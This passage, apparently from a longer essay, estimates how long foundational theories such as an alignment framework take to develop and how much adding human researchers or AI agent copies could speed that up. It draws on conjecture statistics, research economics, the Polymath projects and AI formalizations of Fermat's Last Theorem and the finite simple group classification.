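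The hardest conjectures are still open, so averaging only the solved ones would make the wait look too short. The group therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose 50 conjectures have been open for 20 years and mathematicians solve one of them in the next year. The estimated share still open then falls by one-fiftieth. A conjecture that has been open for 30 years counts as open in each of those 30 yearly steps and then drops out of the calculation, so nobody has to guess when it will be solved. A smooth curve fitted to the results has a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. About half of all conjectures are therefore still open a century after someone poses them.

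Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. They couldn't rule out a simple model in which each open conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year. Under that model, the average wait is 100 years, and half of conjectures are solved within 69 years. AI Impacts' curve corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.6 per cent and an average wait of about 169 years.

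Both figures have serious problems. Hisano and Sornette warn that the number of mathematicians has grown enormously, so a year in 2000 represents far more effort than a year in 1850. They also suspect that many quickly solved conjectures are missing, because a problem somebody solves in five years seldom becomes famous. Bergal adds that people may remember an old conjecture better if somebody has solved it.

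The date we count from also makes a big difference. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41 per cent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, by 2024. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1 per cent chance a year also gives 41 per cent over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. At the same rate, the chance of one in the remaining 12 years was about 11 per cent.

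The shape of the curve may be more informative than the half-life. Suppose a typical proof needed ten steps in a row, each taking ten years on average. The average wait would be 100 years, but fewer than one conjecture in 10,000 would be proved in its first 20 years, because all ten steps would have to go unusually fast. If each conjecture instead had a constant 1 per cent chance of being proved each year, 18 per cent would be proved in that time. The data fit a constant chance reasonably well, which suggests that the wait is more for somebody to have the right idea than for a long chain of steps to be completed. This is weak evidence, because a mixture of short and long chains could produce the same curve, and Hisano and Sornette found that several other curves fitted about as well.

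These rates also predate the AI proofs of 2026. By April of that year, AI models had solved over half the problems in a test called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Sempere's *Measure is unceasing* (2023) provides a useful baseline from before these proofs. It lists 206 conjectures that were open in late 2022 and applies Laplace's rule of succession, under which the longer a problem has been open, the less likely it is to be settled in the next year. By this rule, mathematicians would settle between 11 and 24 of the conjectures within five years.

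Conjectures are an imperfect guide to foundational insight. A conjecture is a well-posed question, while people looking for a framework often can't yet state their question. And all these studies measure elapsed time, so a conjecture that nobody has worked on since 1920 looks as hard as one that a hundred people have since failed to prove.

### Decades or a few years?

Calculus, algebraic geometry and, if we start with Planck, quantum mechanics each took decades of elapsed time. Working time can be much shorter. Einstein took four to six years to develop general relativity, and Turing needed about a year for his theory of computation. An estimate of decades therefore has to include the years in which other people were developing a theory's ingredients, and it applies to a new theory only if that theory also has to wait for its ingredients.

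The other reading is that a framework comes within a few years once the ingredients exist. Quantum mechanics and computability fit this well, since in both cases several people reached the theory at almost the same time. But Lagrange is a counterexample. By about 1800 he had the inequality for derivatives on which Cauchy would base his definition, and he badly wanted a foundation for calculus. He tried to build it on infinite series instead, because he believed that every function could be written as one. Cauchy's book came some twenty years later. Einstein, too, had nearly everything he needed in 1912 and took three more years. This reading also relies on hindsight, since it was easy to say in 1936 that the ingredients for computability had been ready in 1931, but somebody working in 1931 couldn't have known that.

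Both readings draw only on finished theories. Einstein spent much of his later career looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. A fair sample would include that attempt as unfinished after some thirty years, just as the Kaplan–Meier method includes open conjectures. Nobody has compiled such a sample for frameworks, and doing so would be hard because a missing concept usually has no name until someone finds it. Leaving out failures makes theory look faster than it is, counting years of neglect as time the problem required makes it look slower, and the choice of starting date can bias the estimate either way.

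| Theory | Elapsed time | Working time | Main wait | Found more than once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus, up to Cauchy | about 150 years | up to 37 years from the 1784 prize | interest, then a tool | partly, by Bolzano |
| Calculus, from Cauchy to 1872 | 51 years | up to 51 years | concepts | yes |
| General relativity, 1907–1915 | 8 years | 4 to 6 years | a concept, and a person who knew the mathematics | partly, by Hilbert |
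| Algebraic geometry, 1949–1973 | 24 years | about 15 years from 1958 | concepts | partly, by Dwork |
| Quantum mechanics, 1925–1928 | 2.5 years, or 28 from Planck | 2.5 years, or up to 28 | experiments and a concept | yes |
| Computability, 1931–1936 | 5 years | about 1 year for Turing, several for Church | a concept | yes |
| Information theory, 1928–1948 | 20 years | under 9 years, part-time | a person with time for it | partly, by Wiener |

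For people thinking at human speed, this record supports the view that a framework takes at least roughly one to six years to develop when its ingredients are already available. If a field has to invent several concepts one after another, 15 to 50 years is more realistic. Soares's 25-year pieces fall within the longer range, so they are plausible only if alignment still lacks several concepts that depend on one another.

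## How much time extra researchers save

Small groups developed most of the theories in the historical record, so we can't tell from the theories' dates what difference a thousand more people would have made. In Soares's toy model, adding people stops helping once there are forty. Most economic models of research have no such limit. In those models, each new researcher adds less than the last, but enough of them can produce any rate of progress.

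### Leaders who go their own way

In 2023 Soares explained why he thinks alignment researchers' efforts don't add together. He wrote that people with the vision and drive to lead research set off in new directions when they arrive. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's, and he didn't think that adding a third leader, John Wentworth, really sped up either of them. He had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success. He doesn't blame anyone for this, because the range of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and those who do seldom share the same one.

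He also describes a toy model in which every leader's direction would work, but only after 30 years of study. With a hundred leaders, the first success would still come 30 years after the first leader began, no sooner than with one.

Soares thinks a leader with support staff and perhaps a like-minded partner or two might go about twice as fast. That would cut the 30 years to 15, whereas adding new leaders saves no time in the same model. This estimate only covers the first few helpers around each leader, though.

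One reader replied that nobody expects a million people to build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people. The reader added that coordinating a group is a separate skill, and that a researcher's first few failures at it prove little. Another reader blamed the field's culture, in which people would rather invent their own formalism than extend someone else's, whereas academic journals push authors to build on earlier work. If either reader is right, better management would help. But Grothendieck's seminar had a common direction, a strong leader and plenty of helpers, and the Weil conjectures still took about fifteen years to prove from the time he started.

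### The fastest of many attempts

Soares gives every direction the same length to keep the model simple. He accepts that real directions differ in length and that new people therefore shorten the wait at least a little. How much they shorten it depends on how the lengths vary.

Suppose a direction takes at least ten years of study, plus a random time that averages 20 years. Suppose also that the random time is exponential, meaning that after the first ten years, an unfinished attempt has the same chance of succeeding in any month, however long it has run. The chance that one attempt is still unfinished *t* years after the minimum is e^(−*t*/20). For *N* independent attempts, the chance that all are unfinished is e^(−*Nt*/20). The random time until the first success is therefore also exponential, with an average of 20/*N* years, so the fastest attempt takes 10 + 20/*N* years on average.

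| Independent attempts, one person each | Average years until the first succeeds | Person-years spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 20 | 11 | 220 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 1,020 |

Three extra attempts halve the wait. Another sixteen save four years, and the eighty after that save less than one.

One of Soares's readers left out the minimum and made the whole 30 years random. The fastest of *N* attempts then takes 30/*N* years, the same as if the researchers had divided the work perfectly. So researchers who never cooperate can still save a lot of time, and the disagreement with Soares is mostly about how much of the 30 years is a fixed minimum. Mathematical conjectures seem to have a roughly constant chance of being solved each year, which suggests that the random part can be large. Frameworks have historically taken one to six years once the ingredients existed, suggesting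 a minimum well below ten.

The calculation optimistically assumes that every direction eventually works. Several readers thought it more likely that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. Suppose only one direction in ten can work, and the times are otherwise the same. A single researcher then has a 10 per cent chance of ever succeeding. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one can work is 88 per cent, and when one does, the first success takes about 21 or 22 years on average, because only two or three of the 20 could have worked. With 100 attempts, success is almost certain and takes a little over 12 years. Extra attempts help more here than in the first calculation, and much of the benefit is a higher chance of succeeding at all.

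But Soares also worries that the directions that work may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones. If so, the field needs at least two rounds, and the second can't begin until the first has produced something to learn from. Two rounds take 20 + 40/*N* years, which is 60 years for a single line of researchers and 22 years with 20 attempts in each round. More people still help a great deal, but the minimum has doubled to 20 years.

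Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), a follow-up to his 1966 study of parallel attempts, found that it pays to back more approaches when the benefits are large and when each approach has a low chance of success. Combining parallel and sequential attempts, by trying several approaches at once and then several more, brought higher profits, but going beyond two rounds added little. His projects had a recognisable finish, however. In theoretical research, the first success can go unnoticed, as Bolzano's definition of continuity did for decades, and reaching it sooner then saves no time.

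### Talking too much and repeating each other

Researchers who work together have to spend time communicating. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to be taught by the people already doing the work. Brooks also attributed the delay to communication. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes this overhead as growing with the square of the team's size, because every member may need to talk to every other. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people, and a team of fifty has 1,225.

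Say each person loses 1 per cent of their working time for every colleague they have to keep up with. A team of *n* people then does the work of *n* × (1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)) people working undisturbed. Twenty people do the work of about 16, and fifty do the work of about 25. Beyond fifty or so, each newcomer makes the team slower, and a team of eighty does hardly more than the team of twenty did. (The 1 per cent is invented, but any fixed cost per colleague produces a peak somewhere.)

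Managers avoid the peak by splitting people into groups that seldom talk, but the groups then risk doing the same work. Many innovators make the same innovation within a short time of each other, as Jordan, Fermi and Dirac did with the behaviour of electrons. Gabrovski (2017) models this in *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth*. In his model, firms choose projects without coordinating, so some projects attract several firms and others attract none, which wastes effort and slows economic growth.

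This can quickly get worse. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices.

| Researchers | Different ideas tried, on average | Gain from doubling the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 90 per cent |
| 100 | 63 | 37 per cent |
| 200 | 87 | 13 per cent |

Doubling the field from ten researchers nearly doubles the number of ideas tried, while doubling it from 200 adds 13 per cent. A coordinator could do better by giving each of the first hundred researchers a different idea, but any researchers beyond that would have nothing new to try.

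### The duplication exponent

Economists sum up these losses in one number. Their idea production function gives the yearly growth rate of technology as

α *S*^λ *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The duplication exponent, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0. If λ is 3/4, twice as many researchers make progress 1.68 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make it about 32 times as fast. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as many researchers.

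β doesn't affect how many times faster a large field reaches a fixed goal than a small one. Both have to find the same ideas, including the hard ones at the end, so the time each needs is proportional to 1/*S*^λ.

The figure of 3/4 has weak support. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to forecast how fast AI could drive technology, but they take it from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who had assumed it. The figure is hard to estimate because slow progress despite more researchers could mean that researchers duplicate each other's work or that the remaining ideas are harder. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously without any rise in economic growth, as Trammell recounts in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, but that fact alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

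When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.29 per cent a year with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and by 1.25 per cent with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. Both pairs come from Bloom and colleagues, who lowered β when they lowered λ to fit the same history. A λ of 1/2 with a β of 1.6 also gives 1.25 per cent. We can't determine from long-run growth figures which pair is right, yet a hundredfold increase in researchers would produce a hundredfold speed-up with the first pair and only a tenfold one with the last.

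MacAskill and Moorhouse cite two other pieces of evidence. Jones and John Williams found some support for a λ above 1/2. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that about half of the apparent duplication is actually a fall in researchers' average ability as research expands, because the most able people become researchers first. Adding AI copies wouldn't lower average ability in this way, which suggests a λ closer to 1 for them. If half the gap between 3/4 and 1 disappeared, λ would be about 0.88, and doubling the number of researchers would make progress 1.83 times as fast.

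All these figures describe whole economies, where new researchers can spread out over medicine, steel and software without getting in each other's way. Ten thousand people working on a single theory can't do that, so their λ is probably lower. λ may not be constant either. In the example with 100 ideas, it falls from 0.93 for the first doubling in the table to 0.18 for the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume fixed exponents, though it notes that economists often write the equation that way. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from a month later, keeps λ fixed.

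Whether it is fixed matters much more for automated researchers than it did for people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. They warn that the added researchers might duplicate work or struggle to divide the most valuable research. They also report estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the "returns to research effort" in three areas of AI. If returns are above 1, progress would keep accelerating after full automation. But in the equation above, these returns correspond to λ/β, so they don't determine λ any better than economic growth does.

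### A ceiling on useful effort

If λ is constant and above zero, no project has a minimum time. For example, if one person would need 25 years to develop a theory and λ = 3/4, ten million people would need about an hour and a quarter. This is implausible, and Trammell designed his July 2026 model to address the problem.

He points out that a second factory doubles the output of robots, while a second copy of a paper is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

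Trammell calls anything that lets people divide and recombine work "parallelization technology". Examples would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for running a team of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort equals the smaller of two quantities, the research inputs and the capacity to use them in parallel. If a field can use at most 500 researchers at once, growing from 400 to 50,000 helps no more than growing from 400 to 500.

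Soares's first toy model has this kind of ceiling, at forty people. He later claims that a leader can go about twice as fast with help, which amounts to a ceiling of two people's worth of useful effort in each research direction.

A ceiling can rise, since better tools let more people work together. Trammell distinguishes three cases for a future in which AI does all the research and its progress keeps adding researchers:

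- If the capacity to work in parallel grows at least as fast as research inputs, the ceiling never matters and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, only later.
- If it grows just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

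He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. If that is right, historical estimates of λ come from a period when fields were below their ceilings, so we can't use them to find the ceilings. He also expects automation to raise the ceiling in one large jump. New copies of an AI system start with everything the others know, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training, which removes much of the overhead that Brooks described. After that, finding ways to use even more copies at once becomes a research problem with its own ceiling.

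Some evidence suggests that AI research hasn't reached a hard limit yet. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers METR's assessment of Anthropic. He points out that more labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments preventing it. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, though they could still appear later. The doubling is weaker evidence against Trammell's ceiling, because Davidson adjusts labour for quality. Some of the doubling may therefore come from better or faster researchers, neither of which requires dividing the work any further. Naam is more pessimistic in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), arguing that extra agents mainly save time on problems already within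 reach.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time and recording how far each group gets. Every group would start from the same point, so the inefficiency of working in parallel wouldn't be confused with the gradual exhaustion of easy ideas, as it is in economic data. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much the software changes the limit on what adding agents can achieve.

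If people need a theory within a year or two, the current limit on how much extra researchers can speed up the work matters more than how that limit grows in the long run. The limit is probably low in a field whose researchers can't yet list its open problems.

### If progress rises only with the logarithm

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a gentler limit, which they credit to Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would take the easily divided tasks first, leaving later arrivals with harder-to-divide ones. They model this by replacing *S*^λ with the natural logarithm of *S* and leaving out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They choose the units so that adding a few researchers today has the same effect as it would with λ = 3/4. Multiplying the number of researchers by *m* then speeds progress up by a factor of 1 + 0.75 ln *m*.

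The table compares this with a constant λ of 3/4 and with a version of Trammell's ceiling set, purely for illustration, at ten times the current number of researchers.

| Researchers multiplied by | Speed-up with λ = 3/4 | Speed-up with λ = 3/4 and a ceiling at ten times | Speed-up with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 32 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
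| 10 million | 178,000 | 5.6 | 13 |

In their conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow ten-million-fold over the decade after AI matches human researchers. Under their main model, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, this increase produces more than 300 years' worth of technological progress in ten years. If the model uses the logarithm of research effort instead, the same increase raises yearly growth about 13-fold, from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent. They argue that AI would probably bring a century of progress in a decade, but they concede that this variant makes the case unclear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

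For a theory that would take today's field 25 years, a 13-fold speed-up leaves almost two years of work. Cutting that to one year would take about 80 trillion times as many researchers.

The logarithm can't be a general law. It implies that progress would stop if the field shrank to about a quarter of its present size, yet science progressed with far fewer people than that in 1930. The constant exponent is equally doubtful for very large increases. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers in the world grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, so there is little historical evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase and none about a ten-millionfold one.

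This uncertainty matters less for modest growth in a small field. If agent foundations grew from a few dozen people to a few hundred, the formulas would give a speed-up of between roughly three and six times, unless the ceiling is lower. Their estimates differ greatly only for very large increases, such as adding a million automated researchers.

### When many copies make one attempt

A million copies of an AI system may amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts. The calculation for the fastest of *N* attempts assumed that one attempt's failure doesn't change the chance that the others will fail. But copies of one system have the same training, so by default they are likely to favor and dismiss the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

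A hundred copies of Einstein made in 1912, while he was working on general relativity, could have checked his calculations much faster and might have explored the alternatives to his 1913 theory. But they would all have started with the mistaken belief about weak gravitational fields that helped lead him astray.

Suppose there is an even chance that a system's training leads every copy to dismiss the concept it needs, in which case they all fail. Otherwise, each copy has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. One copy then succeeds 5 per cent of the time and 20 copies succeed about 44 per cent of the time, but even a million copies cannot exceed 50 per cent. Twenty researchers with independent blind spots, each with the same 5 per cent chance, would succeed 64 per cent of the time.

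Copies of an AI count as separate attempts when luck decides the result, as when a known method works on some tries and fails on others. They also save time when the work divides into different pieces, since ten copies can collect ten different sets of examples even if they think alike. But they count as a single attempt when the same mistaken belief holds them all back, and foundational insights often require someone to give up such a belief.

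Giving the copies different instructions can make their work more varied to some extent. A developer might tell each copy to assume that a different accepted idea in the field is false. This works for ideas that somebody has thought to list, but not for assumptions nobody has noticed. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain, but he says that today's copies are much less varied. For now, someone who wants twenty independent attempts at a new concept may do better with a few differently trained systems and some stubborn people than with another million copies of the best model.

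## Results from large teams of people and of AI agents

Cases in which many people or AI agents worked on the same problem are better evidence of how a large group would do on one theory than economy-wide estimates of the duplication exponent are.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large crowd could do mathematics together. According to Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration*, he hoped the crowd could find a solution without anyone having to think very hard. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions. If a fixed fraction of the squares is marked, say one in a hundred, and the board has enough dimensions for that fraction, the marked squares must include a complete line, wherever the marks go. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved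 this in 1991 with tools from another branch of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

He announced one within six weeks, according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*. Fewer than fifty people took an active part, and the project's timeline lists notable contributions from 23 of them. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Gowers had posted a plan before anyone joined, but the participants ended up using a different one, so this small group did work out part of the approach together. It helped that they already knew the theorem was true.

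The eighth Polymath project started from a proof by Yitang Zhang. In May 2013 Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. His argument uses a pattern of *k* whole numbers that can be shifted along the number line. He showed that if *k* is large enough and the pattern is suitable, infinitely many of the shifted patterns contain at least two primes, which can't be further apart than the pattern is wide.

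Participants could lower the bound by finding narrower patterns, by showing that a smaller *k* was enough, or by improving Zhang's estimate of how evenly primes are distributed. People working on one of these needed only a number or two from the others, so they could all work at the same time. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) gives most of the successive bounds.

| When | Who | Largest gap |
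|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath | 4,680 |
| Late 2013 | James Maynard and, separately, Terence Tao | 600 |
| February 2014 | Polymath, using the new method | 252 |
| April 2014 | Polymath | 246 |

The crowd made Zhang's bound about 15,000 times smaller in a few months, and Maynard then made the crowd's bound about eight times smaller. But his proof was much simpler, and it didn't need Zhang's difficult estimate, which some participants had spent the summer improving. Individuals came up with both new ideas, and the crowd was very good at improving the bounds that each idea gave.

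*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes several other Polymath projects that began well but stalled because the first ideas ran into obstacles and too few people kept paying attention. The fifth project, which began in 2010, didn't solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, but Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet* notes that it contributed to Tao's proof in 2015. Tao also needed a theorem by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł that hadn't been proved in 2010.

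### A hundred mathematicians and one proof

The classification of finite simple groups was the largest division of labour in pure mathematics. A finite group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups. The theorem sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Most of the articles appeared between 1955 and 2004, according to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*.

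The leading idea for classifying the finite simple groups came before the large team that worked on it. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group by looking at a symmetry that undoes itself when repeated, and all the symmetries that commute with it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group has such a symmetry, apart from the cyclic groups of odd prime order, which mathematicians already understood. *CFSG* (Testa, 2026) explains how the argument continues. If the list of finite simple groups were incomplete, there would be a smallest group missing from it. All its smaller parts would be built from groups on the list, so mathematicians can go through the possible forms of the commuting symmetries and show that each leads either to a known group or to a contradiction.

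Different people could work on many of these cases. Many were already doing so by 1972, when Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step programme for the remaining work. He announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but Geoffrey Mason had left a long manuscript on one large case unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of about 1,200 pages. A good plan had let a hundred people work in parallel, but one neglected case still delayed the proof by 21 years.

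The mathematicians also made discoveries they hadn't planned. Zvonimir Janko found a new exceptional group in 1965, nearly a century after the previous one, and others soon discovered more. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted the existence of the largest, the Monster, in 1973.

### Team size and field size across millions of papers

These are a few famous cases, so larger samples are a useful check. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They gave each paper a disruption score based on later papers. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of the paper's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average of these values. It is near 1 when the paper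 has replaced earlier work and near −1 when people use it as an addition to that work.

As teams grew from one person to fifty, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking, patents by 30 and software by 50. Most of the effect remained when the same people moved between small and large teams. Alexander Petersen and colleagues have pressed the main criticism, that the disruption score depends on the length of a paper's reference list. When a paper has more references, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of those references as well, which lowers its score even if it is equally original.

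In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in large fields the same papers remain the most cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans conclude that publishing so many papers makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed. But citations are a poor measure of progress, and a stable set of classics may only mean that a field has found sound foundations.

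Neither study shows that adding people to a problem delays new concepts. Large teams may form mainly around problems that somebody has already worked out how to approach, in which case their papers would look less disruptive even if team size had no effect.

### Agent teams with the same total computation

Researchers can give the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents while keeping the total computation equal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated among themselves, and some had both a coordinator and debate. In other teams, the agents worked separately and their answers were combined at the end. The table gives average success rates.

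| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In the financial task, one agent could read news and regulation, another could read the company's filings, and a third could study its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, an agent had to make an object, such as a wall, from its ingredients. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, though both were already easy to see, and used much of its allowance on messages.

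Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and team designs, but the results varied enormously. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this variation to whether a task can be divided. That explanation fits the two extremes well, but they tested only six kinds of task, which differ in many other ways. Their best-supported statistical result is instead that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent.

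They also tried teams of up to nine agents on the web research task. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents and got worse with more, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Brooks's argument about communication predicts such a peak, though here it came at a much smaller size than in the invented example of a team of fifty.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that are hard to divide because each fact leads to the next, such as who was mayor of the city where a certain book's author was born. With a total of 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) for thinking, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the best of five team designs averaged 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed to 42.6 against 42.3 per cent.

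Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. The summary one agent passes to another can't contain more information about the answer than the first agent had. A team can therefore do better than a single agent only if the single agent makes poor use of the information it has. When they replaced 70 per cent of the words in the context with random ones, a team working in sequence overtook the single agent.

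Equal total computation is a strict test of whether dividing work is efficient, but someone facing a deadline may not care about efficiency. Ten agents that use five times as much computation as one agent would do worse on this test, even if they finished in half the time. The experiments were also short. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas a team of agents in 2026 can work for days.

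### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a five-year project to do the same translation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines, containing 29,500 intermediate theorems.

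If there were fifty agents, they worked a total of 550 agent-days, so one agent working alone might have needed a year and a half. This estimate assumes the agents didn't duplicate each other's work, and nobody checked it by repeating the run with fewer agents.

People wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes suggested priorities. From the start, the agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's exposition of Wiles's proof, but their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which.

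The agents proved some results in a different order from the one in which people had discovered them. According to the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, on the first day they proved that the special primes Taylor and Wiles had used to repair the argument in 1994 exist. They didn't finish the part they needed of Barry Mazur's work from the 1970s until the fifth day. The agents could start with the 1994 step, which came last for the people who found the proof, because they already had every statement.

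The agents' forecasts were poor, too. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that night.

Two months later Axiom, an AI company, announced that its staff had directed dozens of agents to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. The translation is 43.1 million lines long. In a 2024 discussion on Lean Zulip, a forum for users of the language, one participant had called the job hopeless for humans because of its length, but well suited to AI because the arguments are fairly elementary. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they gave the agents an initial blueprint, and that the finished proof follows the original one from 100 milestones to the end result.

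Axiom reports 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published literature. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team took another route. So agents working from an existing proof can repair parts of it. Both projects, however, proved theorems that people had already proved. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, only what formalization can now do.

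### Why translating a proof divides so well

Someone translating an existing proof already knows which lemmas it needs, whereas mathematicians looking for a new proof often don't know which lemma they need until another attempt has failed. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof and never allowing a published statement to change. One agent can then prove a theorem by assuming three unproved lemmas while three others work on the lemmas. The theorem is complete when all four have finished.

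This removes most of the arrows from the graph. In the six-step project described earlier, the longest chain took 12 years because the theorem had to wait for a definition and its repair. If everyone had known the final definition and all the statements in advance, no step would have had to wait, and six people could have finished in six years, the length of the longest single step. Translators can usually reduce the time further, because an agent stuck on a hard lemma can split it into easier ones and leave those for others.

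Lean also makes the pieces easy to combine, because an agent can use someone else's theorem without reading the proof, which the computer has already checked. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and a false or distorted statement compromises everything that relies on it. On one Prove2Me project, an agent built part of a proof on a lemma that another agent then showed to be false, and the first agent had to restate it. People therefore check the main statements before the agents start. Chen and colleagues also leave the choice of goal and milestones to people.

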